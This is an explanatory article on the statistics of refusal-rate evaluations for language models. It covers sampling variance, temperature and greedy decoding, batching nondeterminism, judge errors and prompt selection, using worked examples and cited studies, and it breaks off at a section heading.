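# Sampling variance and prompt selection in refusal-rate evaluations

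## What does a refusal rate measure, and why does it vary?

A refusal rate is the share of a set of requests that a language model declines to carry out. Developers and outside researchers use it to check whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests and whether it also refuses harmless ones. The rate depends on which requests the evaluator sends, how many times, and under what conditions, and on who classifies the replies.

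*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines a refusal as a case in which a model declines a task because of safeguards, the measures a developer builds in to stop users from eliciting harmful material. However, an evaluator sees only the text of the reply, and a safeguard, a misread question or plain inability can all produce "I can't help with that". For measurement, a refusal is therefore any reply that the scoring rule labels as one.

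### From prompts to a percentage

The evaluator starts with a list of n prompts and sends each one to the model under chosen settings. One complete reply to one prompt is a rollout. The number of rollouts per prompt, K, may be one or several. A classifier called the judge then labels each rollout as refusal or compliance. The judge is usually a second language model with written instructions, since few teams can pay people to read tens of thousands of replies. The evaluator then calculates the fraction of each prompt's K rollouts that were refusals and averages those fractions over the n prompts.

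Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gives an idea of the scale. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperature settings, and so had 70,080 rollouts to label. (A seed starts the random number generator, so a new seed normally means a fresh rollout.)

A high refusal rate is desirable when the requests are harmful, like the 876 that Larsen took from the AdvBench and HarmBench collections. When the requests are harmless, every refusal is a mistake, and the rate measures over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023) is a small hand-written test suite for over-refusal, built around safe prompts such as a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, contrast that question with a prompt from another over-refusal set, a request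 for an email resembling a phishing attempt in order to understand the warning signs. Refusing that request might be an error, or it might be the developer's policy.

Evaluations need to report separate refusal rates for prompts a model should refuse and prompts it should answer. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,300 prompts of the first kind and 1,350 of the second. A flawless model would refuse 49% of the combined set, the same overall rate as a model that refused 49% of the prompts at random.

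### How one prompt can get two outcomes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(logit / T), where T is the temperature, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats.

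Suppose that a reply will almost certainly open with one of two tokens, "I" (as in "I cannot help with that") or "Sure", and that the logit of "I" is higher by 1. The model then samples "I" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so the less likely token comes up more often.

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so inference engines, the programs that run models, normally switch to greedy decoding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this as taking the token with the highest logit at every step. Beyer and colleagues call greedy decoding the dominant setup in research on how well models withstand attacks, although deployed chatbots sample their replies.

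One early token can determine the whole reply, because the model conditions each new token on the text so far. To find such turning points, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, went through GPT-3.5 replies token by token, substituted likely alternatives and had the model complete the text many times from each. In one trivia question, the right answer remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the completions converged on a wrong one. Some turning points were punctuation marks or words with no obvious bearing on the answer.

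The fork between refusing and complying tends to come at the very start of a reply. Refusals open with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training changes a model's output mostly over the first few tokens. Howard and colleagues use this pattern in their software, which can typically detect a refusal after a few tokens. If replies to a prompt open with "I" 73% of the time and "Sure" the other 27%, and "I" usually leads to a refusal and "Sure" to compliance, then the model refuses that prompt in roughly 73% of rollouts. The trivia example came from step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that when a model reasons before replying, the fork may come well before the visible answer begins.

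### Five prompts and one run

The refusal probability, p, is the chance that a given model, at given settings, refuses a given prompt on one rollout. The refusal rate is the average of p over the prompts, but the term can also mean the estimate of that average from rollouts. Because p changes with the settings, Larsen's twenty rollouts per prompt are best treated as four batches of five (K = 5), one for each temperature, rather than one batch of twenty (K = 20).

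If a refusal scores 1 and an answer scores 0, the average score for a prompt is p, the probability of a refusal. A refusal is 1 − p above this average, and an answer, which has probability 1 − p, is p below it. The average squared distance from the average is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is the sampling variance, the variation between rollouts of the same prompt. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5.

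Take a set of five prompts, A to E:

| Prompt | Refusal probability p | Sampling variance p(1 − p) | Squared distance of p from 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.102 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.102 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.048 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.032 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.462 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.068 | 0.150 |

The true refusal rate is 68%, but an evaluator who runs each prompt once cannot get that figure, because five yes-or-no labels only yield multiples of 20%. The model always refuses A and B and never refuses E, so the measured rate depends on C and D. The model answers both in 5% of runs (0.1 × 0.5), which gives a rate of 40%. It refuses both in 45% of runs (0.9 × 0.5), which gives 80%. In the remaining 50% of runs it refuses one of them, which gives 60%. Two evaluators who each run the set once, on the same model with the same settings, will therefore report different rates 54.5% of the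 time.

Prompt D accounts for 74% of the variance between runs, and prompt C accounts for the rest. D contributes so much because the model is as likely to refuse it as to answer it on any single rollout, not because the prompt is flawed.

### The server and the judge

The four sources of variation in a refusal rate are decoding, the serving system, the judge and the choice of prompts.

The serving system is the hardware and software that run the model, and it can alter a reply even under greedy decoding. Servers process requests in batches, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of this variation to batch size, which changes with the number of other users. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A different batch size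 can change the order of additions and therefore the last digits of the logits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this is enough to change which token is chosen when the top two have nearly equal logits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy outputs also differ with the type and number of graphics processors.

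Batching seems to have little effect on refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the labels for the same prompts under different batch conditions on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. After a manual review of 63 apparent changes, it put the rate of genuine changes in behaviour at about 0.16%. Of the 63, 17 were real and 46 came from the automated scoring, for instance when the model had refused both times in different words.

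Judges make both random and systematic errors. More rollouts reduce the effect of the random ones, provided they are equally likely to go in either direction. Larsen found random errors by looking at prompts for which a model had given five byte-identical replies. The judge, which ran at a temperature above zero, still gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such prompts with Qwen 2.5 7B and 1 of 643 with Llama 3.1 8B. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also reports inconsistent verdicts when language models judge the same safety task repeatedly.

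Collecting more rollouts does not remove systematic errors. A judge that mistakes one answer in ten for a refusal turns the true 68% of the five-prompt set into an expected 71.2%. The size of the error can also depend on the model under test. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges of harmfulness on more than five million responses and found that their verdicts diverged by up to 24% across models, even though all four models derived from the same base model. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as a different output style could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it labels safe, by as much as 0.24.

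A refusal rate also depends on how partial answers are counted. Larsen's judge labelled each rollout as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Gemma 3 12B refused in 78.5% of rollouts and gave partial answers in 14.4%, while Qwen 3 8B refused in 92.5% and gave partial answers in 6.5%. If partial answers count as compliance, Qwen's refusal rate is 14 points higher than Gemma's. If they count as refusals, the gap shrinks to about 6 points (99.0% against 92.9%). Putting a clearer definition in the judge's instructions may not change its verdicts. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found them generally unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from the one they had learned in training. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check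 a judge's labels against human labels on a representative sample.

### These prompts, or prompts like these

The choice of prompts is the remaining source of variation, and in many sets it is probably the largest. Beyer and colleagues say that harmful-request sets usually contain 100 to 500 prompts, and they cite evaluations that used as few as 40, often with little or no record of how the researchers chose them. The mix of prompts matters as much as the number. Larsen sorted the 876 prompts into twelve categories of harm, and requests for copyrighted text drew the most compliance, at 45.9%. An evaluator who adds more of these requests will report a lower refusal rate for the same model.

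Prompt variance measures how much p differs from one prompt to another. For the five-prompt set it is 0.150, the average of the last column in the table, and the average sampling variance is 0.068. By the law of total variance, the two add up to the total variance of a single label from a randomly chosen prompt, 0.218. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this law to language-model tests and calls prompt variance the "variance of the conditional mean" and average sampling variance the "mean conditional variance". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise, respectively. Both papers deal mainly with tests of ability, where the label is right or wrong, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no outcome.

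Whether the margin of error should include prompt variance depends on the estimand, the quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate. The estimand could be the refusal rate on the n prompts used, or the rate across the wider population of prompts they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for tests of ability, between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not the second.

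In an example from Wang, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness in their answers, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is better on those questions, and repeating the test would give the same result. But a score would typically shift by about five on another 100 questions from the same source, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better on such questions in general.

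Suppose the five prompts came from a large pool in which their five values of p are equally common. An evaluator who drew five prompts from the pool and ran each a million times would know the rate on those five almost exactly, but that rate would vary between draws with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Repeatedly running the original five prompts once each gives a standard deviation of about 12 points. Prompts A, B and E add nothing to this spread between runs, but they account for 89% of the prompt variance.

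A developer who wants to know whether an update changed the model's behaviour on a fixed list of 200 requests can ignore prompt variance, because only the rate on that list matters. Wang compares this to a driving-theory test with published questions. Someone who writes that a model "refuses 95% of requests for help with weapons" is making a claim about a wider population of requests, so the uncertainty has to account for the other prompts the evaluator might have drawn.

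That second claim assumes that the prompts are random draws from a larger population, which is hard to check. Miller calls this population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Researchers mostly write or collect the prompts in safety sets by hand, and Beyer and colleagues describe the common sets as repetitive in structure and made up mostly of short, single-turn requests in English. At best, then, the population is the prompts that the same researchers might have written on another day, which may have little in common with what users send.

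## How often does a model answer the same prompt differently?

The October 2026 revision of Larsen's study measures how often four small open models answer the same prompt differently. Its 876 harmful prompts (491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench) are plain requests, without the extra text that attackers add to get past safeguards. Each model answered every prompt twenty times, five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0).

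The flip rate is the share of prompts whose label changes at least once across their rollouts. Over all twenty rollouts, it averaged 24.9% and ranged from 18% to 28% between models. The table also gives the rate over the five rollouts at each temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
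| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Flips became more common at higher temperatures, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. Llama's flip rate more than quadrupled between temperatures 0 and 1.0, while Qwen 3's rose by about half, with nearly all of the increase between 0 and 0.3. Even under greedy decoding (temperature 0), 5% to 12% of prompts changed label because of the serving system and the judge. Of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at that setting, 9 were the cases described earlier in which identical replies received different labels.

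A prompt with one odd label in twenty counts the same toward a flip rate as a prompt with ten. Larsen therefore also reports a Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of a prompt's rollouts that have its most common label. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, so its SSI is 10/20, or 0.5. The index is 1 when all the labels agree and about a third when they split evenly three ways. Mean SSI ranged from 0.938 for the two Qwen models to 0.965 for Gemma. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8, which was true of 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model. More than half of the prompts that flipped were therefore fairly consistent, with at least 16 labels in 20 agreeing. The index does not show which label was most common, so a prompt that the model refuses 18 times in 20 has the same SSI as one that it answers 18 times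 in 20.

The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text. Of the 112 copyright requests, 100 (89%) were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests, 20% of the misinformation requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are unsure whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. Those 100 prompts make up 11% of the whole set, and an unstable prompt has by definition flipped, so a set without copyright requests would probably have a much lower flip rate.

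### More rollouts, more flips

The flip rate also depends on K, the number of rollouts per prompt. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, it refuses on all K rollouts with probability p^K and answers on all of them with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of seeing at least one flip is therefore 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K, which grows with K:

| Refusal probability p | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
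|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

For the same model, the five-prompt set from the previous section has an expected flip rate of 14% with two rollouts per prompt, 27% with five and 38% with twenty. With a very large number of rollouts, the flip rate mostly shows whether a rare outcome is possible at all, which is closer to the purpose of repeated-sampling stress tests such as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026).

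Flip rates from different K are therefore not comparable, even within one study. Larsen's four models had an average flip rate of 19% over five rollouts at a temperature of 1.0 and 24.9% over all twenty, but the second figure comes from four times as many rollouts, which makes a flip more likely to appear, and it also mixes four temperatures. The chance that two rollouts of the same prompt disagree is a better number for comparisons. It equals 2p(1 − p), twice the sampling variance, and an evaluator can estimate it without bias from any K of two or more.

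Howard and colleagues give a real example of the dependence on K. They took the prompts that each of seven open models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each. For the largest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, about 95% of replies at a temperature of 1.0 were still coherent refusals, but 14.2% of the prompts received at least one coherent non-refusal. If every reply had the same 5% chance of not being a coherent refusal, regardless of the prompt, that figure would have been about 40%, so most of the variation must come from a minority of prompts.

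A flip rate is hard to interpret without details of how it was measured. Howard and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 1.0, only 3.2% of the prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused under greedy decoding drew a non-refusal in ten rollouts. Larsen found a flip rate of 23.6% in five rollouts for the same model at the same temperature. Howard and colleagues used yes-or-no labels, different prompts and a sampling method that discards unlikely tokens, whereas Larsen let the model draw from its whole vocabulary. Howard and colleagues also left out every prompt that the model answered under greedy decoding.

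### Partial answers and unreliable judges

Larsen's headline figures count a change from a refusal to a partial answer as a flip. With only two labels, the average flip rate falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. The 11.4% means that on about one prompt in nine, the model complied fully on some of its twenty rollouts but not on others. These two lower rates are more relevant to a yes-or-no refusal rate than the 24.9%.

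The judge can produce flips even when the model is consistent. Suppose a model always refuses a set of prompts and the judge misreads one reply in a hundred at random. Over twenty rollouts, 18% of the prompts will appear to flip (bottom row of the table above), while the measured refusal rate will fall by only about one percentage point. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found a likely source of such errors in aisev, an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set a temperature for its judge, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, and borderline items switched between pass and fail on identical runs.

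Larsen had two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, label 35,040 replies from two of the models. The judges agreed on 89% of them. For Llama's replies, the flip rate was 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku's labels, as shown in the table, and 32% with Llama 3.1 70B's. When Larsen kept only the replies on which the judges agreed, the average flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

The comparison cannot establish that the 9.3-point drop equals the share of flips caused by judge error. Judges tend to disagree about borderline replies, which are more common when the model's answers vary, so the filter removes real variation along with the errors. It also leaves fewer rollouts per prompt, which by itself lowers the flip rate. The drop can also understate judge error, because two judges can make the same mistake and leave a false flip in the data. Still, the drop shows that a good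 part of the measured instability involves replies that are hard to classify.

### Larger models

Evidence on larger models is limited. The best comes from Jordan (2026), *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, which studies whether models become more willing to grant a request after refusing a bigger one. To find prompts whose outcome could change, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts once each to six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, using the providers' default settings. Jordan then resent each refused prompt four times to the model that had refused it, except for prompts in the harmful category. Two judges labelled each reply. The figures below give the share of prompts that received both a refusal and a non-refusal, counting only replies on which the judges agreed and only prompts with at least three such replies.

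| Model | Mixed outcomes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 1.9% | 462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.0% | 833 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.1% | 297 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 1,311 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.0% | 336 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.0% | 702 |

These shares look lower than Larsen's, but they do not show that larger models are more consistent. Jordan drew four new rollouts rather than five or twenty, and used harmless and controversial prompts rather than harmful ones. Jordan also looked only at prompts that the model had already refused once, so a prompt that a model refuses 10% of the time had only a 10% chance of being sampled. The rule on agreement also dropped many of the disputed replies, where changes are most likely. Under a looser rule, which counted a reply as a non-refusal unless both judges called it a refusal, the shares rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan advises readers to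 treat the figures as orders of magnitude and not to rank the models by them.

GPT-5.6 sol's low share may partly reflect its default settings, which seem to make its sampling nearly deterministic. In Jordan's main experiment, 23.3% of pairs of its replies to the same conversation setup were identical character for character, compared with under 0.7% for every model from the other two providers.

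For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 15 plainly harmful biology requests to 19 models, most of them frontier models, five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times, so none of their prompts flipped. Four of these were Anthropic models, whose refusals all came from a filter on Anthropic's servers rather than from text the model wrote. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once, so one prompt flipped for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times, so between one and three prompts flipped. A model that refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing has little room to vary, so a low flip rate on extreme prompts doesn't predict the rate on borderline ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) also reports that deployed models refused inconsistently between runs.

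None of these studies repeats Larsen's design (the same prompts, many rollouts and controlled temperatures) on frontier models. There is good evidence that some prompts get mixed outcomes from current production models, but it is much less certain how many do.

### One prompt's label and the average over many

Larsen also tested how reliable a single run is. For Llama 3.1 8B, one label drawn from a prompt's twenty matched the most common of the twenty 92.5% of the time. This is the mean SSI under another name, because the chance that a random draw matches the most common label is exactly the SSI. (It is slightly below the 0.944 that Llama scored in the comparison of models, probably because Larsen used a different judge.)

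Earlier versions of the paper recommended at least three rollouts per prompt, based on such figures. The 2026 revision replaces that minimum with advice that depends on temperature, because the 92.5% figure pools four temperatures, which few evaluators do. Under greedy decoding, a single run matched the majority label 98.7% of the time, and Larsen considers one rollout enough. At a temperature of 1.0, a single run matched 90.3% of the time, and three rollouts reached only about 95%. Larsen recommends three rollouts at low temperatures, more at high ones, and ten when pooling temperatures.

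The revised advice is more sensible, but the test behind it overstates reliability. At a fixed temperature, it compares rollouts with the majority label of a set of five that includes them. For a prompt with p = 0.5 and yes-or-no labels, a single rollout drawn from the five matches their majority label 69% of the time, the majority of three matches it 81% of the time, and the majority of all five always matches it. Each would match the majority label of a fresh batch of five only half the time. The test overstates reliability most for prompts whose labels are most uncertain.

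No fixed number of rollouts suits every prompt. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p = 0.9, the majority of three rollouts will be refusals 97% of the time. If p = 0.6, the majority will be refusals only 65% of the time, and using nine rollouts raises that to just 73%. An evaluator who needs to know how a model treats one prompt would do better to report an estimate of p than a majority label.

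If a single run gives 7.5% of prompts a label other than their usual one, the measured refusal rate may be off by less than 7.5 points, because the unusual labels can offset each other. Answering a prompt the model usually refuses lowers the rate, and refusing one it usually answers raises it.

The average of single-run labels is an unbiased estimate of the refusal rate, even when all the unusual labels go the same way. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts 90% of the time. A single run will record about 10 answers, all of which differ from the majority label, but on average it will still give the true refusal rate of 90%. Replacing each label with the majority of many rollouts would wrongly give 100%. In general, if a model refuses a prompt with probability p, a single label (1 for a refusal, 0 for an answer) has an expected value of p, so the average of n single labels has an expected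 value equal to the refusal rate over those n prompts.

What remains is random error. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated runs. If the labels of different prompts vary independently, then for one rollout per prompt

SE = √(mean of p(1 − p) / n).

If the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.04, the standard error over 876 prompts is √(0.04 / 876) = 0.0068, or about 0.7 percentage points. The 7.5% disagreement figure makes 0.04 a reasonable assumption. For a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p) is always between half the probability of the less common label and that full probability, so the mean would be between 0.0375 and 0.075 and the standard error between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Even if p were 0.5 for every prompt, the standard error would be only 1.7 points. These figures are for the rate on a fixed list of prompts and leave out prompt variance.

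The formula can fail if the labels are not independent, and in practice they may not be. Gemma 4 E4B refused 967 WildJailbreak prompts under greedy decoding. When Howard and colleagues sampled replies to those prompts at a temperature of 2.0, the model still refused 86.3% of the time on average, but with a standard deviation of 5.1 points across ten seeds. Independent labels would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 1.1 points. A likely cause is using one seed for a whole run. If the random number generator restarts from the same seed for every request, each prompt gets the same sequence of random numbers, so a draw that favours "Sure" over "I" on one prompt will tend to do so on many others. Larsen also reused five seeds, so 0.7 points may be too low for that study. Giving each prompt its own seed avoids the problem.

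In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2025), Song, Wang and colleagues directly measured how much a model's average score on a whole test varies between runs, using tests of ability rather than refusal. Across seven models, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 0.5 points on MixEval, which has 4,000 questions, and 2.5 to 4.9 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. MixEval also asks for short answers, so the difference reflects the type of task as well as the number of items. The spread showed no consistent relationship with model size.

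In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated refusal tests on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The gap between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts changed by 1 to 6 percentage points between runs. With 100 prompts of each kind, a net change of six labels is enough to change the gap by 6 points.

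## Does setting the temperature to zero solve the problem?

An evaluator who wants the same refusal rate on every run can set the temperature to zero, which normally means greedy decoding. One rollout per prompt should then be enough, and anyone with the same model and prompts should get the same labels. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives the usual reason, "to achieve as much repeatability as possible". But Beyer and colleagues list "greedy decoding only" among the weaknesses of safety evaluations.

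### Greedy decoding rounds each prompt up or down

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature. Miller's example is a true-or-false question that the model answers with a single token, so at temperature zero it always gives the more likely answer. In a refusal test, a prompt that the model refuses 60% of the time would count as always refused, and one it refuses 40% of the time as never refused.

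Suppose the refusal probability p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the prompts. The average is 1/2 and the prompt variance is 1/12. Greedy decoding turns half the values into 0 and the other half into 1. The average is still 1/2, but every prompt is now 1/2 away from it, so the prompt variance is 1/4, three times as large.

In Miller's second example, p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with an average of 2/3. Three quarters of the prompts have a p above 0.5, so greedy decoding gives a rate of 3/4. This raises the measured rate by 8 points and the prompt variance about fivefold.

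| | p from 0 to 1, sampled | p from 0 to 1, greedy | p from 1/3 to 1, sampled | p from 1/3 to 1, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Prompt variance | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/27 | 3/16 |
| Average sampling variance | 1/6 | 0 | 5/27 | 0 |
| Total variance of one label | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 3/16 |

In the first example, greedy decoding converts sampling variance into prompt variance without reducing the total. More rollouts can reduce sampling variance but not prompt variance. With 100 prompts and one rollout each, the standard error is 5 points with either sampling or greedy decoding. Four sampled rollouts per prompt lower it to 3.5 points, but four greedy rollouts repeat the same reply and leave it at 5.

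Those standard errors include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. If only the 100 prompts on the list matter, greedy decoding does better than Miller's argument suggests. In the first example, rounding up on some prompts offsets rounding down on others, so a greedy run would typically miss the list's true average by 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 points for a single sampled run. Two sampled rollouts per prompt are as accurate as the greedy run, and three are more accurate. In the second example, the rounding errors do not cancel, and the greedy rate is about 8 points too high on average, however long the list is.

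This bias tends to make the model look better than it is. Like the majority labels discussed earlier, it turns a 90% refusal probability on harmful requests into a measured rate of 100%, and a 10% refusal probability on harmless requests into 0%. Greedy decoding and sampling give the same result on prompts that the model always refuses or always answers, so the bias should be small for plainly harmful requests and larger for borderline ones.

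Real replies have many tokens, and the greedy reply can differ from the more common outcome. Suppose a reply opens with "I" 40% of the time, "Sure" 35% and "Here" 25%, and only "I" leads to a refusal. Greedy decoding then refuses every time, although the model would comply in 60% of sampled rollouts. Such large mismatches are probably uncommon. Howard and colleagues' results for Qwen 3.8 27B, described above, suggest that most prompts refused under greedy decoding are also refused in nearly all sampled rollouts.

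Miller recommends reading the probability of the answer token directly from the model, which removes the sampling variance without changing the temperature. This works for single-token answers, but whether a model has refused usually depends on a longer reply, so the evaluator has to sample several replies instead.

### Why greedy replies still vary

Even under greedy decoding, small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses. Thinking Machines showed that these differences come mainly from variation in batch size, not from the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor finishes parallel calculations, which is a common explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time, but multiplying one row on its own gave different numbers from multiplying it in a batch of 2,048 rows. A server that received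 identical batches would therefore produce identical replies.

To see how much batching matters, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the standard kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the graphics processor, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical.

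With the early version of these kernels, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, even after some improvement. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured a slowdown of only about 4% with the batch-invariant mode now in vLLM, a widely used inference engine. The two tests used different models and hardware, but speed is now a weaker reason to avoid the mode. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, another engine.

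Most differences in wording do not change the label. Rane gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 3,380 questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Restarting the engine with the same settings changed 24.56% of the replies but only 1.38% of the grades. Sending the same questions in a different order changed 29.00% of the replies and 1.72% of the grades. With batch-invariant kernels, neither restarting the engine nor reordering the questions changed any tokens.

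Refusal labels may be even less sensitive, because replies often diverge only after the opening words that determine whether the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues found that rerunning prompts with greedy decoding reproduced 12% to 58% of replies exactly, but changed only 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal labels.

Kadadekar's paired test, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, directly measured how batching affects refusals. Automated scoring found changes in 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of labels on ability questions. The manual review described earlier cut the safety figure to about 0.16%, but this is approximate because one person did the review.

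Kadadekar then reran 55 cases in which a label had changed, using the same hardware. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 of the 55 labels changed again, and with the batch-invariant kernels none did. The 22 in 55 doesn't measure how common such changes are, because Kadadekar chose the cases for their instability. But the comparison is good evidence that the standard kernels caused the changes, since nothing else differed between the two runs.

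In a further test of 15 models, between 0% and 2.39% of each model's safety labels changed. Models whose wording changed more also tended to have more label changes (correlation 0.91). Of the changes, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. Kadadekar scored these replies by matching text patterns, without manual review, so some of the changes are probably scoring errors.

Larsen's greedy flip rates are much higher, but they cover five rollouts per prompt and include changes to and from partial answers as well as judge errors.

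Sending one request at a time avoids the batching problem for single replies. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), five identical requests sent this way produced the same tokens with exactly the same probabilities. Longer tasks still varied under the same precaution. With greedy decoding, one model passed three of eight multi-step tasks on the first run and five on the second. Refusal tests in which a model uses tools or holds a long conversation may also vary between runs.

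### Engines and providers

Even repeatable results can depend on the inference engine. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on six engines with greedy decoding, one request at a time, on the same type of graphics processor. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.47% on a set of school mathematics problems with the Transformers engine and 61.87% with Ollama. Each engine gave the same score for all twelve random seeds, so repeating the test on only one engine would not have revealed the 16.6-point gap.

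Much of that gap came from default settings. The researchers had prepared the prompts themselves to keep them identical, but Ollama added an extra token to the start of each one. It also penalised the model for repeating words. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.35. Other differences came from rounding and from how the engines broke ties between tokens. On a 198-question science test, changing how one engine broke ties shifted the same model's score by 3.54 points, or seven questions.

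The choice of engine also affected safety results. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all the attacks on every engine. The researchers traced the causes only for tests of ability, so it is unclear how much of the 8.9-point difference comes from default settings. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 left the gaps in the mathematics scores almost unchanged, which shows that greedy decoding neither causes nor solves the problem.

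Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, found similar effects in three models of about 1 billion parameters. One setup ran the same copy of the model as the baseline but prepared the prompts differently, and 16 of its 33 scores still differed significantly from the baseline under greedy decoding. The researchers recommend greedy decoding for comparing engines because it removes sampling noise, leaving only the differences between the engines.

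The provider of a hosted model can change any part of the system without notice. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of machine translation, used a hosted Gemma 4 model under a name with no version number. During the study, the average reply shrank from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of 300 replies were empty, although the code, prompts and parameters had not changed. The model had begun to use up its token limit on reasoning before answering. In a refusal evaluation, a judge might count those empty replies as refusals. Pape and colleagues advise anyone testing a hosted model to report the provider, the exact model name, the date and all parameters, and to repeat important tests.

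### The judge needs its own settings

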